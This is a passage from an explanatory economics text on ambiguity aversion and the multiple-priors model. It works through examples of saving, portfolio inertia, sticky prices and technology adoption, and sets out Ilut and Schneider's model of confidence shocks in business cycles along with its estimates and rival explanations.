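
Under risk, E[z] is zero, so only the last term can increase saving, and it does so only if the third derivative, u‴, is positive. Economists call this condition prudence. Under ambiguity, the worst-case mean of z and u″ are both negative, so the middle term is positive whatever the value of u‴. As Ilut and Schneider put it, precautionary saving then requires only that the person dislikes uneven consumption.

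Suppose a household has $100,000 this year and expects to earn $80,000 next year. Its savings earn no interest, it cares equally about both years, and it has quadratic utility (u‴ = 0). It saves $10,000 to spend $90,000 in each year. If next year's income is equally likely to be $60,000 or $100,000, it still saves $10,000. But if it knows only that its expected income is somewhere between $70,000 and $90,000, it plans for $70,000 and saves $15,000.

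Most utility functions that economists use satisfy the prudence condition, so risk also leads to saving in their models. But the effect of a small risk, unlike that of ambiguity, grows with the square of its size. A household with linear utility would be worse off under ambiguity but would not save more, because it does not care in which year it spends its money. Ilut and Schneider add that adjustment costs have a similar effect to a dislike of uneven consumption. For example, a company has a stronger reason to build up reserves if sudden cutbacks are expensive.

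### Staying out of a market

An investor can put a share θ of their wealth into an asset with an uncertain return and keep the rest in a safe bond. The asset's expected excess return, R, is its expected return minus the bond's return. With the same risk aversion and standard deviation as before, a share θ is worth θR − 0.04θ². If the investor knows R, the best share is R/0.08.

Now suppose the investor's best estimate is R but the true mean could be 2 percentage points higher or lower. A buyer uses R − 0.02. An investor who sells the asset short, which is a bet that it will do badly, uses R + 0.02. The best shares are:

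| Best estimate of excess return | Share with risk alone | Share with ambiguity as well |
|---|---|---|
| −5% | −0.625 | −0.375 |
| −1% | −0.125 | 0 |
| 1% | 0.125 | 0 |
| 3% | 0.375 | 0.125 |
| 5% | 0.625 | 0.375 |

When the estimate is 1 percent, a buyer fears an expected loss of 1 percent and a short seller fears one of 3 percent. The investor therefore neither buys nor sells short, even though trading is free. Dow and Werlang (1992), in *Uncertainty Aversion, Risk Aversion, and the Optimal Choice of Portfolio*, were the first to derive this kind of inaction. In the 1988 version, they state it in terms of prices. Expected utility theory implies exactly one price at which an investor neither buys nor sells short, whereas aversion to uncertainty implies a range of such prices that widens as the aversion grows.

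More risk shrinks an investor's share but never drives them out of the market. If the standard deviation doubled to 0.4, an investor who expected 5 percent would cut their share from 0.375 to about 0.09. If the doubt about the mean grew from 2 to 5 percentage points instead, the same investor would leave. Within the range of inaction, small changes in the estimate don't change what the investor holds. Economists call this portfolio inertia.

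Ilut and Schneider cite two laboratory studies of asset markets that found such behaviour. They also cite a survey of American households by Stephen Dimmock and colleagues, in which people more averse to ambiguity were less likely to own stocks but tended to hold more of their employer's stock. This fits the idea that people stay with what they know, although the survey cannot show that ambiguity aversion caused these choices.

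Ambiguity can cause inaction even without the usual economic explanations, which are transaction costs and irreversible investments that make it worth waiting for news. Ambiguity can also shorten a wait. In a model of job search that Ilut and Schneider describe, greater ambiguity about future offers makes a worker stop searching sooner, because accepting an offer is the only way to avoid the ambiguity. Greater risk makes the worker search for longer.

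### Pessimism that follows the plan

A person who is certain of one pessimistic belief can match any single choice of an ambiguity-averse person, but the two behave differently once their circumstances change. Ilut and Schneider illustrate this with a government transfer programme that pays people in bad states and taxes them in good ones, so heavily that they end up better off in the bad states.

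Suppose a worker earns $100,000 in a good year and $60,000 in a bad one, and values every extra dollar equally. The chance of a bad year is somewhere between 40 and 60 percent. A programme takes $40,000 from the worker in a good year and pays the worker $40,000 in a bad one.

| | No programme | Full swap | Half-size programme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income in a good year | $100,000 | $60,000 | $80,000 |
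| Income in a bad year | $60,000 | $100,000 | $80,000 |
| Value to a fixed pessimist (60% chance of a bad year) | $76,000 | $84,000 | $80,000 |
| Value to an ambiguity-averse worker | $76,000 | $76,000 | $80,000 |

The pessimist likes the full swap best because it pays more in the state they expect. The ambiguity-averse worker gains nothing from the full swap because it makes the bad year the profitable one, and in the worst case they then give that year a 40 percent chance instead of 60 percent. This worker gains from the half-size programme, which removes all the ambiguity.

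A company that replaces a range of beliefs with one pessimistic forecast can therefore hedge too much. In the plant example, suppose the chance of low demand lies between 23 and 43 percent and the company has chosen the large plant. Moving money into home batteries, whose payoffs are the reverse of the plant's, raises the worst-case value only until the investment is evenly split. Beyond that point, high demand becomes the worse outcome for the company, and the worst-case value falls. A planner who assumed a 43 percent chance of low demand would put everything into batteries, expecting to earn 59.3 million, and would leave the company as exposed to high demand as it had been to low demand.

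Epstein and Schneider make the same point about investors in *Ambiguity and Asset Markets* (2010). Economists can calculate today's asset prices by assuming a pessimistic investor, but this shortcut can mislead them about how people would respond to a new policy.

Because the worst case depends on a person's position, people with the same information can act as if they disagree. Ilut and Schneider describe a study by Claudio Michelacci and Luigi Paciello of how households respond when a central bank announces low future interest rates. Low rates hurt lenders and help borrowers. If the announcement is ambiguous, lenders act as if it is credible and borrowers act as if it is not, so the announcement is less effective. A planner who consults a supplier and a customer about the same ambiguous news might likewise hear two pessimistic forecasts that contradict each other.

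### Pilots, new markets and hedges

Managers often run a small pilot to limit what is at stake. This works well against risk, because the loss from risk shrinks faster than the expected gain as a project gets smaller. Under risk alone, any project with a positive expected return is therefore worth doing at some scale. Small pilots work less well against ambiguity. Suppose a company thinks a venture in a new country will return 3 percent but cannot rule out anything from −2 to 8 percent. A $1 million pilot has a worst-case expected loss of $20,000, and a $100,000 pilot has one of $2,000. Shrinking the pilot reduces this loss but never turns it into a gain, so the company needs another reason to run one, usually what it expects to learn. It can treat the worst-case expected loss as the price of that information.

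Entering many unfamiliar markets at once may not help either. Suppose an investor spreads half their wealth equally over ten markets with unrelated returns. With the risk aversion and standard deviation used earlier, the loss from risk falls from 1 percent of wealth to 0.1 percent. If the investor cannot rule out a mean of −2 percent in all ten markets, the loss from ambiguity stays at 1 percent. Epstein and Schneider explain that holding more assets does not make an investor more confident about each one.

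Diversification helps if the investor is sure that the estimates cannot all be badly wrong together. In one of Epstein and Schneider's examples, the sum of the squared errors has a fixed limit, and the loss from ambiguity shrinks with the square root of the number of assets. With ten markets and a limit of 0.02², the loss falls to about 0.3 percent. In another example, someone has split a fairly transparent pool of mortgages into two opaque parts. Any unexpected gain in one part is a loss in the other, so an investor who holds both in equal amounts faces no ambiguity about the mean, even though each part is ambiguous.

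Epstein and Schneider also show that inertia can arise at a portfolio that is hedged but still risky. Suppose the electricity company can no longer build the small units, but can replace part of plan C, building nothing, with a share of the large plant. Building nothing earns least under high demand, so a small share of the plant is a hedge. At a share of about 3 percent, the company would earn 18.2 million under high or low demand and 20.9 million under medium demand. Since the forecasters agree that medium demand has a one-third chance, the position is risky but not ambiguous. If the chance of low demand lies anywhere from 13 to 53 percent, the company should stop at that 3 percent, and a slightly better or worse forecast would not change this.

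### Sticky prices

Ilut, Valchev and Vincent (2020), in *Paralyzed by Fear*, use the same reasoning to explain why companies often leave their prices unchanged. A company learns about demand from its past sales, so it knows most about demand at the prices it has already charged. Its worst-case belief about demand changes at the current price. If it considers raising the price, it fears that customers are very sensitive to price and will leave, but if it considers a cut, it fears that they are insensitive and will buy little more.

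Suppose a shop sells 100 units at $10 each, and each unit costs the shop $5. The shop does not know exactly how many it would sell at other prices.

| Price | Units sold | Profit at the middle estimate | Worst-case profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| $9 | 105 to 130 | $470 | $420 |
| $10 | 100 | $500 | $500 |
| $11 | 80 to 95 | $525 | $480 |

A shop that relied on its middle estimate would raise its price to $11. Under the multiple priors model, the shop keeps its price at $10 until its unit cost passes $6, and only then raises it to $11. It would do this even if printing new labels were free.

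If the shop had also charged $12 for a while, it would know the demand at that price too and would be more likely to return to $12 than to try $11.50. Ilut and Schneider report that the theory explains this return to old prices, which is hard to explain with a fixed cost of changing prices. It also explains why the data contain both small and large price changes, and why a price becomes less likely to change the longer it has lasted.

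This explains why prices stay the same when nothing else changes, but not why they stay the same during inflation, which erodes a fixed price. Ilut and colleagues attribute that to a second source of ambiguity. Companies do not know how closely prices in their own industry follow the general price level, so a company that raised its price in line with inflation could end up with a different price from its rivals. In their estimated model, changes in monetary policy have larger and longer-lasting effects on the real economy than in standard models. The evidence is indirect because it comes from a model that fits price data, not from observations of what managers believed.

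### Slow adoption of technology

Farmers in poor countries are often slow to adopt profitable crops, and economists have usually blamed risk aversion. *Risk, ambiguity and the adoption of new technologies* (Ross, Santos and Capon, 2012) tested this explanation in a village in Laos where mills were offering contracts for a new variety of rice at guaranteed prices. The new rice earned roughly $200 more per hectare, about a quarter of the average annual income per person. The researchers interviewed 66 of the village's 69 household heads and had them choose between bets for a prize of about $2.50. Some bets had known odds, and others used an urn with an unknown mix of balls.

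Ross and colleagues measured each farmer's attitude to ambiguity by the value, in Lao kip, that the farmer implicitly placed on the unknown urn. Farmers who valued the urn 5,000 kip (about 60 cents) less were around 7 percentage points less likely to grow the new rice. Those who did grow it planted it on about 10 percentage points less of their land. None of the three measures of risk aversion had a significant effect. Ross and colleagues conclude that information about new crops would speed up adoption more than insurance would.

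The study is small and took place after most of the farmers had already tried the new rice, which might have changed their attitudes. Just over half of the farmers also preferred the urn with unknown odds to the one with even odds. The results may explain why some farmers planted less of the new rice than others, but they do not show that ambiguity aversion held back the village as a whole. *Risk and Ambiguity Preferences* is consistent with the study's main finding. In its field experiments in rural India, ambiguity-averse people were far more likely to stay with rice seeds they knew.

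In *The Roles of Risk and Ambiguity in Technology Adoption*, Barham, Chavas and colleagues ran similar experiments with 191 grain farmers in Minnesota and Wisconsin and found the opposite. Ambiguity-averse farmers adopted genetically modified corn sooner. In any given year, a farmer who had not yet adopted it was about 50 percent more likely to do so if their ambiguity aversion was one standard deviation higher. For modified soybeans, the increase was 13 percent and not statistically significant.

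Barham and colleagues suggest that this is because much of the modified corn resists insects, whose attacks are hard to predict. Modified soybeans only tolerate weedkiller, and farmers can already predict fairly well where weeds will grow. The old corn was therefore the more ambiguous choice. This explanation fits the theory well, but Barham and colleagues did not record which type of modified corn each farmer planted, and the difference between corn and soybeans was only borderline statistically significant. Still, the study shows that planners should not assume that the familiar option is the less ambiguous one. For example, a utility that keeps an ageing power station because it knows the technology may know very little about when the station will fail.

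Rivals can also make not investing the ambiguous choice. Ilut and Schneider describe models in which the return on an innovation depends on how much other companies invest. A company may then fear being left behind more than a failed project, and an industry of cautious companies can invest so much that outsiders think they are too optimistic.

### Whether worst-case valuation is paranoid

Epstein and Schneider defend judging every plan by its worst case against critics who say only a paranoid person would do so. They argue that the critics confuse the beliefs a person takes seriously with all the beliefs that are logically possible. Someone facing an urn with an unknown mix of red and blue balls might consider only chances of red from one third to two thirds, even though the urn could contain no red balls. Epstein and Schneider add that anyone who calls this worst-case model extreme has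 to show that its axioms lead to extreme behaviour, which they say nobody has done.

Ilut (2026) adds in the lecture slides *Ambiguity in Macroeconomics and Finance* that a person with a narrow belief set can be less cautious than someone with a strong aversion to risk. In the investment example, with an expected excess return of 5 percent, the ambiguity-averse investor puts 37.5 percent of their wealth into the asset, while an investor who has no doubt about the mean but has a risk aversion of 4 instead of 2 puts in only about 31 percent.

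Explaining a refusal of small bets by risk aversion alone implies extreme behaviour at large stakes. Suppose someone refuses to stake 1 percent of their wealth on an asset with an expected excess return of 1 percent. For risk alone to explain this, their risk aversion would have to be above 50. On the same approximation, they would also refuse to stake all their wealth on an expected excess return of 100 percent, which is absurd. Ilut and Schneider cite Matthew Rabin, who made a general argument of this kind in 2000. Ambiguity of 2 percentage points explains the small refusal without implying the large one.

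These replies work only if the belief set is reasonably narrow. Even then, some planners will object that only the least favourable belief counts.

### Why smooth models treat small stakes differently

The smooth ambiguity model, which averages over all the candidate models with a penalty for disagreement, avoids that objection but loses the first-order effect. Suppose a person gives equal weight to two models of a bet, one with a mean return of +2 percent and one with a mean of −2 percent. For a small stake, the penalty has almost no effect and the two means cancel out. What remains is a loss that depends on the variance of the mean across the models, multiplied by the square of the stake:

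loss ≈ ½ × λ × 0.02² × s²

The number λ measures aversion to ambiguity. When half of the person's wealth is at stake, the formula gives the same loss as the multiple priors model only if λ is 200. With that value, the formula becomes 0.04s², which is identical to the loss from risk. When 1 percent of wealth is at stake, it gives one fiftieth of the loss that the multiple priors model gives.

The multiplier model, which penalises beliefs for their distance from a reference distribution, has the same property for a different reason. When the stake is small, a pessimistic belief lowers the expected payoff only slightly, so the minimising belief stays close to the reference distribution. The shift in the mean is roughly proportional to the stake, and multiplying it by the stake gives a squared term again. Under the multiple priors model, by contrast, the worst-case mean is −2 percent however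 small the bet is.

Epstein and Schneider conclude that neither the smooth model nor the multiplier model can explain why people stay out of a market over a whole range of prices. The choice of model therefore matters most for pilots and other small commitments. If the company considering the new country gave equal weight to returns of −2 and 8 percent, it would always invest something under the smooth model, because the average return is positive. Under the multiple priors model, it would invest nothing unless it expected to learn from the pilot or could use it as a hedge.

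## The Ilut and Schneider model of planning under unknown shocks

The investor, the shop and the farmers in the earlier examples each had a fixed range of beliefs, but in practice confidence changes. A bank failure or a trade dispute can make managers less sure about next year well before it affects their sales. Ilut and Schneider built a model of a national economy in which these changes in confidence cause booms and recessions. They circulated a draft in 2012 and published the final version, which uses different data and estimates, in the American Economic Review in 2014.

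### Valuing a plan one period at a time

For plans that run over many periods, Ilut and Schneider use a recursive version of the multiple priors model, in which today's value depends on tomorrow's:

Uₜ = u(Cₜ) + β × minimum over p in Pₜ of Eₚ[Uₜ₊₁]

- Uₜ is the value of the whole plan from period t onwards.
- u(Cₜ) is the utility of what the household consumes in period t.
- β is the discount factor, a number slightly below 1 that gives later periods less weight.
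- Pₜ is the belief set for the next period, which can depend on everything that has happened so far.
- Eₚ[Uₜ₊₁] is the expected value of the rest of the plan under belief p.

If Pₜ always contains a single belief, the formula reduces to ordinary expected utility. Otherwise, the household applies a new worst case each period and takes into account that it may be more or less confident in the next.

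Suppose a shop earns $100,000 in a good year and $60,000 in a bad one, values money in proportion to its amount and cares equally about the next two years. It thinks the chance of a bad first year is between 40 and 60 percent. After a good first year it would be sure that the chance of a bad second year is 50 percent, but after a bad one it could not rule out anything from 30 to 70 percent. The shop works backwards:

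1. After a good first year, the second year is worth $80,000. After a bad one it is worth 0.3 × $100,000 + 0.7 × $60,000, or $72,000.
2. Over both years, a good start is therefore worth $180,000 and a bad start $132,000.
3. The worst-case belief for the first year gives a bad start a 60 percent chance, so the plan is worth 0.4 × $180,000 + 0.6 × $132,000, or $151,200.

A bad first year costs the shop $48,000, of which $40,000 is lost income and $8,000 comes from lower confidence about the second year.

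Larry Epstein and Martin Schneider derived this recursive form from axioms in 2003. Their main addition to Gilboa and Schmeidler's axioms is dynamic consistency, which means that a person who plans for every contingency will still want to follow the plan when one arises.

### Productivity with an unknown mean

In the model, people are unsure about productivity, which is how much output the economy gets from its labour and capital. In the simplest version, the logarithm of next period's productivity is:

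zₜ₊₁ = μₜ − ½σ² + uₜ₊₁

The risky part of productivity is u, a random shock with mean zero and known standard deviation σ. The term −½σ² keeps the average level of productivity at 1 when μₜ is zero. The ambiguous part is μₜ. Households and firms know only that it lies between −aₜ and aₜ, and past data do not help them narrow this range, because over long periods μ looks like random noise.

The width of the range also changes over time:

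aₜ₊₁ = (1 − ρ)ā + ρaₜ + εₜ₊₁

Here ā is the average of a, and ρ is a number between 0 and 1 that determines how long a change lasts. The last term, ε, is the confidence shock. If ā is 0.01 and ρ is 0.9, a shock that raises a to 0.02 leaves it at 0.019 one period later and 0.0181 the period after that. Half of the increase disappears after about seven periods.

Everyone in this economy gains from higher productivity, so the worst-case mean is always −a. When a rises from 0.01 to 0.02, people plan as if productivity will be about 2 percent below normal instead of 1 percent. They would plan the same way after bad news about productivity. But ε is independent of u and has no effect on the true μ, so productivity need not change.

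Similarly, the electricity company in the plant example could switch from the large plant to the small units if a dispute among its forecasters widened its range of probabilities for low demand, even though demand kept growing exactly as before.

### How a loss of confidence reduces hours worked

Ilut and Schneider solve one small example exactly. Output next period equals productivity times the hours people work now, so people choose their hours before they know how productive they will be. Consuming C gives a utility of C^(1−γ)/(1−γ), where γ measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value. Working N hours lowers utility by βN.

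People add hours until the cost of one more equals its worst-case expected benefit. With Z for the level of productivity, this gives N^γ = E[Z^(1−γ)], where the expectation uses the mean −a. Taking logarithms gives a formula for log hours, n:

n = −(1/γ − 1)(a + ½γσ²)

A rise in a therefore lowers log hours by (1/γ − 1) times the rise. If a increases by 0.01, the effect depends on γ:

| γ | Change in hours |
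|---|---|
| 0.5 | −1.0% |
| 0.8 | −0.25% |
| 1 | none |
| 2 | +0.5% |

People who fear low productivity expect to be poorer, which makes them work more, but they also expect each hour of work to produce less, which makes them work less. The second effect is stronger when γ is below 1. With γ at 0.5, a loss of confidence causes a recession in which hours fall by 1 percent and output falls by 1 percent a period later, while productivity stays normal.

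The reverse happens when ambiguity (a) falls below its average. People still plan for below-average productivity, but less cautiously than usual, so employment and output rise although productivity has not improved. An observer might conclude that people had become too optimistic.

In a market economy, confidence affects hiring through the price of finance. Firms in the example sell investors claims on their future output to pay wages now. When investors lose confidence, they pay less for claims that pay off mainly in good times, so hiring becomes more expensive. A rise of 0.01 in *a* also lowers the safe interest rate by 1 percentage point per period, because people try to save more, and raises the average extra return on claims to output by the same amount.

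### News and volatility

A loss of confidence resembles two other shocks that economists use to explain recessions. One is a news shock, which is early information about a change in productivity. The other is a rise in volatility, which makes future productivity shocks larger on average. All three can reduce hours at once, but they have different consequences later:

| Shock | Average productivity afterwards | Size of later productivity shocks | Average extra return on risky assets |
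|---|---|---|---|
| Bad news | Lower | Unchanged | Unchanged |
| Higher volatility | Unchanged | Larger | Slightly higher |
| Loss of confidence | Unchanged | Unchanged | Higher |

If people receive noisy signals about productivity, a false alarm can cause a recession with no fall in productivity, just as a loss of confidence can. But people respond to signals only if the signals are informative, so hours worked have to predict productivity on average. With γ at 0.5, productivity would fall by an average of 1 percent after every 1 percent fall in hours. If only confidence shocks move hours, hours do not predict productivity, so economists can in principle use data to tell the two explanations apart.

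Volatility has a much weaker effect because it enters the formula for hours as ½γσ². To reduce hours by 1 percent when γ is 0.5, the standard deviation of productivity would have to rise from 1 percent to about 20 percent, which would cause very large swings in productivity. A rise of 0.01 in a has the same effect on hours. This is another example of how ambiguity about a mean causes proportional losses even when the stakes are small.

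Confidence and volatility can also move together. In a 2018 model that Ilut and Schneider wrote with Francesco Bianchi, people find it harder to settle on a forecast in turbulent times. The model allows a to change with volatility or independently of it. To separate a from volatility, the three economists compare the extra return on risky assets, which depends on how uncertain people feel, with the measured volatility of the shocks. The model also includes ambiguity about companies' operating costs, which helps explain why investment was high in the uncertain 1970s. Ambiguity about productivity alone would have reduced investment.

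### Solving the model in four steps

Larger models that include capital, prices and a central bank have no exact solution, so Ilut and Schneider solve them approximately in four steps. The figures below come from applying these steps to the small example, with a = 0.01, γ = 0.5 and risk ignored.

1. *Guess the worst-case belief.* If higher productivity is good for everyone, the natural guess is the lowest mean in the range, −0.01.
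2. *Solve the model as if everyone held that belief.* People work 1 percent less than they would without ambiguity. They plan for productivity to be 1 percent lower as well, so they plan for output to be 2 percent lower.
3. *Check the guess.* The value of the plan has to rise with productivity. It does here, since more productivity means more output to consume, so −0.01 really is the worst case.
4. *Simulate the economy with the true process.* People still work 1 percent less, but productivity is normal on average. Output is therefore 1 percent lower, not 2 percent.

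The gap between steps 2 and 4 explains the high average returns on risky assets. Investors pay a price that would be fair in the worst case, and then usually earn more than the worst case.

In step 2, economists usually approximate a large model with linear equations. Under expected utility, this approximation removes the effect of risk on saving and asset prices, and economists need much slower methods to restore it. The effect of ambiguity about a mean remains in the linear equations, so Ilut and Schneider can use standard software to solve and estimate their model.

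The first step is harder when a shock helps some people and hurts others. In a 2020 model by Hikaru Saijo, which Ilut and Schneider summarise, people are unsure about future taxes on capital. Those who own capital fear high taxes and invest less. Those who own none consume less because they fear that low taxes will reduce the transfers they receive. No single guess would be right for both groups. The resulting recession is much deeper than in a model with one typical household.

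### The estimates for the United States

The 2014 article uses a New Keynesian model, in which companies and workers adjust prices and wages slowly and a central bank sets the interest rate. Ilut and Schneider fitted it to US data from the start of 1985 to early 2011. The data covered hours worked, consumption, investment, inflation, interest rates and the amount of disagreement among economists' forecasts in the quarterly Survey of Professional Forecasters.

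Ilut and Schneider measured disagreement by the interdecile range, the gap between the forecast a tenth of the way from the bottom and the one a tenth of the way from the top. If those two growth forecasts were 1 percent and 3.5 percent, for example, the range would be 2.5 percentage points. The model assumes that a is larger when this range is wider. The idea is that a household consults several experts before deciding and loses confidence when they disagree.

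Ilut and Schneider found that productivity and confidence shocks together explain roughly two thirds of the business cycle movements in the main economic series. Confidence accounts for about 70 percent of that, or a little under half of the total movements. A loss of confidence reduces hours, consumption and investment together. It has little effect on inflation because households worry about their future income and spend less, which pushes prices down, while firms worry about their future costs, which pushes prices up.

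The 2012 draft gave confidence a smaller role. It used data from 1984 to early 2010 and estimated a without the survey. Confidence shocks explained this much of the variation over cycles of 6 to 32 quarters:

| Series (2012 draft only) | Share due to confidence shocks |
|---|---|
| Output | 27% |
| Consumption | 52% |
| Investment | 14% |
| Hours | 31% |
| Inflation | 2% |

In the draft's history of the estimated shocks, confidence fell around the 1991 recession, rose during the 1990s boom to a peak around 2000, fell back to near its average by 2005 and collapsed in 2008. At the end of 2008, a was about eight times as far above its average as at the start of that year. But confidence shocks alone imply a longer downturn after 2001 than occurred, and they leave most of the 2008 collapse in investment unexplained.

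In the draft, Ilut and Schneider estimated the model without the survey and used the survey only to check their results. The model's implied range of growth forecasts was about as wide on average as the range among professional forecasters, and the two ranges tended to widen and narrow together. The largest mismatch was in the late 1980s, when forecasters disagreed much more than the model implied. The overall match was useful evidence because the survey had not influenced the estimates. The published article did use the survey in the estimation, so a good match there is weaker evidence.

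Some of the draft's figures are hard to take literally. In the worst case that people plan for, productivity is 0.435 percent lower in the next quarter. Because productivity changes slowly, such shortfalls would accumulate, and its long-run level would be 0.903 instead of 1. Output is 15 percent lower than it would be without this ambiguity, and households are as much worse off as if they had lost about 13 percent of their consumption. The equivalent loss from risk in the same productivity shocks is only about 0.01 percent.

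The large 13 percent figure reflects a technical restriction as well as the evidence on how cautious people are. A range cannot have a negative width, so Ilut and Schneider required the average of a to be at least three standard deviations above zero. The model fit the data better with large swings in a, because these made consumption, investment and hours move together, and under the restriction large swings required a high average.

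### Unequal households

The 2014 model has a representative household, which earns all the wages and owns all the capital. Ilut, Luetticke and Schneider (2025), in *HANK's Response to Aggregate Uncertainty in an Estimated Business Cycle Model*, instead use a heterogeneous-agent New Keynesian (HANK) model, in which households differ in income and wealth. Households can trade bonds in every period but can buy or sell capital only occasionally. They face risk in their own incomes and ambiguity about economy-wide productivity.

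Capital earns a higher average return than bonds, partly because its return is uncertain and partly because it is hard to sell. When capital is harder to sell, households keep more of their wealth in bonds, but when the economy is more uncertain, they save more and the stock of capital grows. Ilut and colleagues use the observed mix of assets to separate the two causes. In a 2026 lecture, Ilut put the premium for uncertainty at 3.2 percent and the premium for illiquidity at 2.3 percent.

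When the model is reduced to a representative household, the uncertainty premium falls to 0.11 percent. Rich households own most of the capital and earn relatively little from wages. When they lose confidence in productivity, they worry mainly about the return on capital, so they try to sell capital, and its price and new investment fall. A representative household also worries about its wages, so it saves more, partly in capital, and this offsets most of its wish to sell.

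Ilut, Luetticke and Schneider (2024), in slides of the same title, report a similar contrast for investment, using data from 1985 to 2019. Confidence shocks explain 72 percent of the variation in investment when households are unequal, but 7 percent when the model has a single representative household. Households that spend all their income as it arrives make up 21 percent of the population in the estimated model, but 5 percent if ambiguity is turned off.

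The slides split the capital premium differently, into 4.7 percent for uncertainty and 1.4 percent for illiquidity. The total changed little between the two versions, so the size of the premium is better established than its causes. The 0.11 percent figure comes from removing the differences between households and leaving the rest of the model unchanged. A representative-household model estimated on its own might need more ambiguity and produce a larger premium.

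Even so, unequal households make the theory more plausible because they reduce the amount of ambiguity it needs. In the 2024 version, people plan for productivity to be 0.13 percent lower in the next quarter and 1 percent lower in the long run. In the 2012 draft, the figures were 0.435 percent and nearly 10 percent. Caution by firms still matters. If firms and workers ignored ambiguity when setting prices and wages, prices would fall about 50 percent more just after a loss of confidence.

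### Disagreement as a measure of ambiguity

The 2014 estimates depend on the assumption that people are less confident when forecasters disagree more, which is not always true. Suppose ten forecasters all predict growth of 2 percent, but each admits that the average outcome could be anywhere from −2 to 6 percent. They agree completely, yet a household that consulted them would have little reason to be confident. Forecasters can also disagree confidently, as the two sides did about the risk of an AI catastrophe.

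Recent data show that disagreement and uncertainty can diverge. The Banque de France, using the European Central Bank's survey of professional forecasters up to the end of 2025, reported less disagreement but heightened uncertainty. In such a period, an index based on disagreement would suggest that confidence was recovering when it might not be.

Economists can instead use the probabilities that individual forecasters assign to different ranges of growth or inflation. But Knüppel and Pavlova (2026), in *Survey design and professional forecasters*, find that structural breaks in the US data complicate comparisons of uncertainty over time. These probabilities also measure risk more directly than ambiguity, because each forecaster has to give a single probability for each range, however unsure they are about it.

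Disagreement still has some value as a measure of confidence. The 2012 draft estimated confidence without using disagreement and found a positive correlation between the two. Even a mediocre measure can help an estimate if it usually moves in the right direction. But the claim that confidence explains nearly half of the business cycle is only as reliable as the link between disagreement and confidence.

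### Rival explanations

Before Ilut and Schneider, many estimated models attributed most business cycles to a shock that changes how efficiently the economy turns investment into usable capital. In the 2012 draft, this shock also has the largest effect on output when the model leaves out ambiguity. But it tends to move consumption and investment in opposite directions, whereas both usually fall in a recession. Confidence has a large role in the estimates mainly because it moves consumption and investment together, so any other shock that does the same could explain some of what the estimates attribute to confidence.

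Economists have modelled several other shocks that can move the economy without any change in productivity, including waves of optimism, asset bubbles and changes in what people think others believe. Ilut and Schneider argue that a loss of confidence differs because it makes people more uncertain about productivity and so usually raises the extra return on risky assets. Asset prices therefore provide a better test than output alone, though not a decisive one, because some of the rival shocks can also affect asset prices.

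Another explanation is that households are too pessimistic. Bhandari, Borovička and Ho (2025), in *Survey Data and Subjective Beliefs in Business Cycle Models*, use household surveys and find that biased beliefs have large effects on the economy. Ilut and Schneider point out that their theory does not predict pessimistic survey answers. An ambiguity-averse person acts as if the worst case were true but need not expect it, just as a risk-averse person can buy fire insurance without expecting a fire. The difference matters for policy because an accurate central bank forecast could correct a mistaken belief, but it would help ambiguity-averse households only if it made them more confident.

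Models of ambiguity without a strict worst case also fit some of the data. *Ambiguous Business Cycles: A Quantitative Assessment* (Altug, Collard and colleagues, 2020) uses the smooth ambiguity model. People in its economy do not know whether changes in productivity growth fade quickly or last. This uncertainty is realistic because both possibilities fit US data from 1947 to 1977 equally well. Even with data up to 2015, a person who started out thinking them equally likely would give the quick-fading version a probability only slightly above 50 percent.

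Altug and colleagues compared their model with the 2014 one, including versions of the latter without some of its frictions. The figures are standard deviations, in percent, after removing long-run trends:

| Model | Output | Consumption | Investment | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ilut and Schneider, full model | 0.92 | 0.86 | 2.57 | 0.89 |
| Same, with flexible prices and wages | 0.49 | 0.56 | 1.05 | 0.11 |
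| Same, with no frictions | 0.65 | 0.22 | 2.89 | 0.25 |
| Altug and colleagues | 1.36 | 0.60 | 6.40 | 0.72 |

In the US data they used for comparison, the standard deviation was 1.29 for output and 6.28 for investment. Their model comes close to both figures but matches consumption and hours less well than the full 2014 model does. They conclude that planning for the worst case makes people too cautious to respond to productivity shocks, unless there are also frictions such as slow-moving prices.

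The comparison is somewhat unfair to the 2014 model, which includes only productivity and confidence shocks. Ilut and Schneider say these shocks explain about two thirds of the cycle, so the model should produce smaller swings than those in the data. But Altug and colleagues are right that ambiguity does not explain the cycle by itself. The 2014 model's utility function corresponds to γ = 1, and at that value a loss of confidence has no effect on hours in the small example. Most of the variation in hours also disappears when prices and wages are flexible. The estimates therefore support a combination of ambiguity and slow-moving prices, and a critic who rejects slow-moving prices has less reason to accept the role of ambiguity.

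The smooth version also provides little evidence that ambiguity aversion causes business cycles. Altug and colleagues found that changing how averse people are to ambiguity barely affected output, investment or hours. Giving people better information at the start had a larger effect, reducing the volatility of investment and hours by about 10 percent in one experiment. They also describe a 2012 model by Rhys Bidder and Matthew Smith, based on Hansen and Sargent's multiplier approach, in which volatility shocks alone produced only 1 to 16 percent of the variability in the main series. The multiple priors model more easily produces large effects from changes in uncertainty alone, because ambiguity about a mean directly changes what people plan for.

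### Shocks that nobody has named

In Ilut and Schneider's model, households are unsure about one number, the average of next period's productivity. They know how productivity affects wages and profits, how large its ordinary fluctuations are and how their own confidence will change over time. Other versions add ambiguity about taxes, operating costs or monetary policy, but the modeller still has to name each variable and specify how it affects the economy.

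A planner can use this approach when unsure about the average of a known quantity. The electricity company, for example, might be unsure whether demand will grow by 1 or 3 percent a year. It could work out how much less to build if the range widened to between 0 and 4 percent, even if demand itself did not change. But a company in 1990 could not have learned to prepare for rooftop solar power from any range for demand growth, because rooftop solar changes what each plan earns at a given level of demand.

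## How large a range of beliefs is reasonable

A company that values plans by their worst case can change its decision by changing the width of its belief set. In the plant example, where the chance of low demand runs from ⅓ − d to ⅓ + d, the company builds the large plant if d is 0.01 and the small units if d is 0.02. A director with a favourite plan could argue for a value of d that favours it. Economists have proposed statistical tests to limit the range, and have tried to measure it with surveys and experiments.

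### A limit for a changing world

Most economic models assume that people know the true average of whatever they are forecasting, so the belief set contains only a single distribution. Ilut and Schneider allow a wider set but exclude any forecast more than two long-run standard deviations from the long-run mean.

Suppose annual growth in electricity demand has averaged 2 percent, with a standard deviation of 1.5 percentage points. If growth is roughly normally distributed, it falls between −1 and 5 percent in about 95 percent of years. Under the limit, the company may consider expected growth rates from −1 to 5 percent for next year.

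The limit rests on an assumption about what the company can learn. In the model, growth in any year differs from its long-run average because of noise and because the mean has shifted, and the company observes only the total. A standard deviation of 1.5 points could come entirely from noise around a fixed mean, or from noise of 0.9 points around a mean that moves by 1.2 points, since 0.9² + 1.2² = 1.5². Ilut explains that no amount of data can separate the two. But the company can see how far growth has strayed from its average in total, and use that to judge how far the mean might stray next year.

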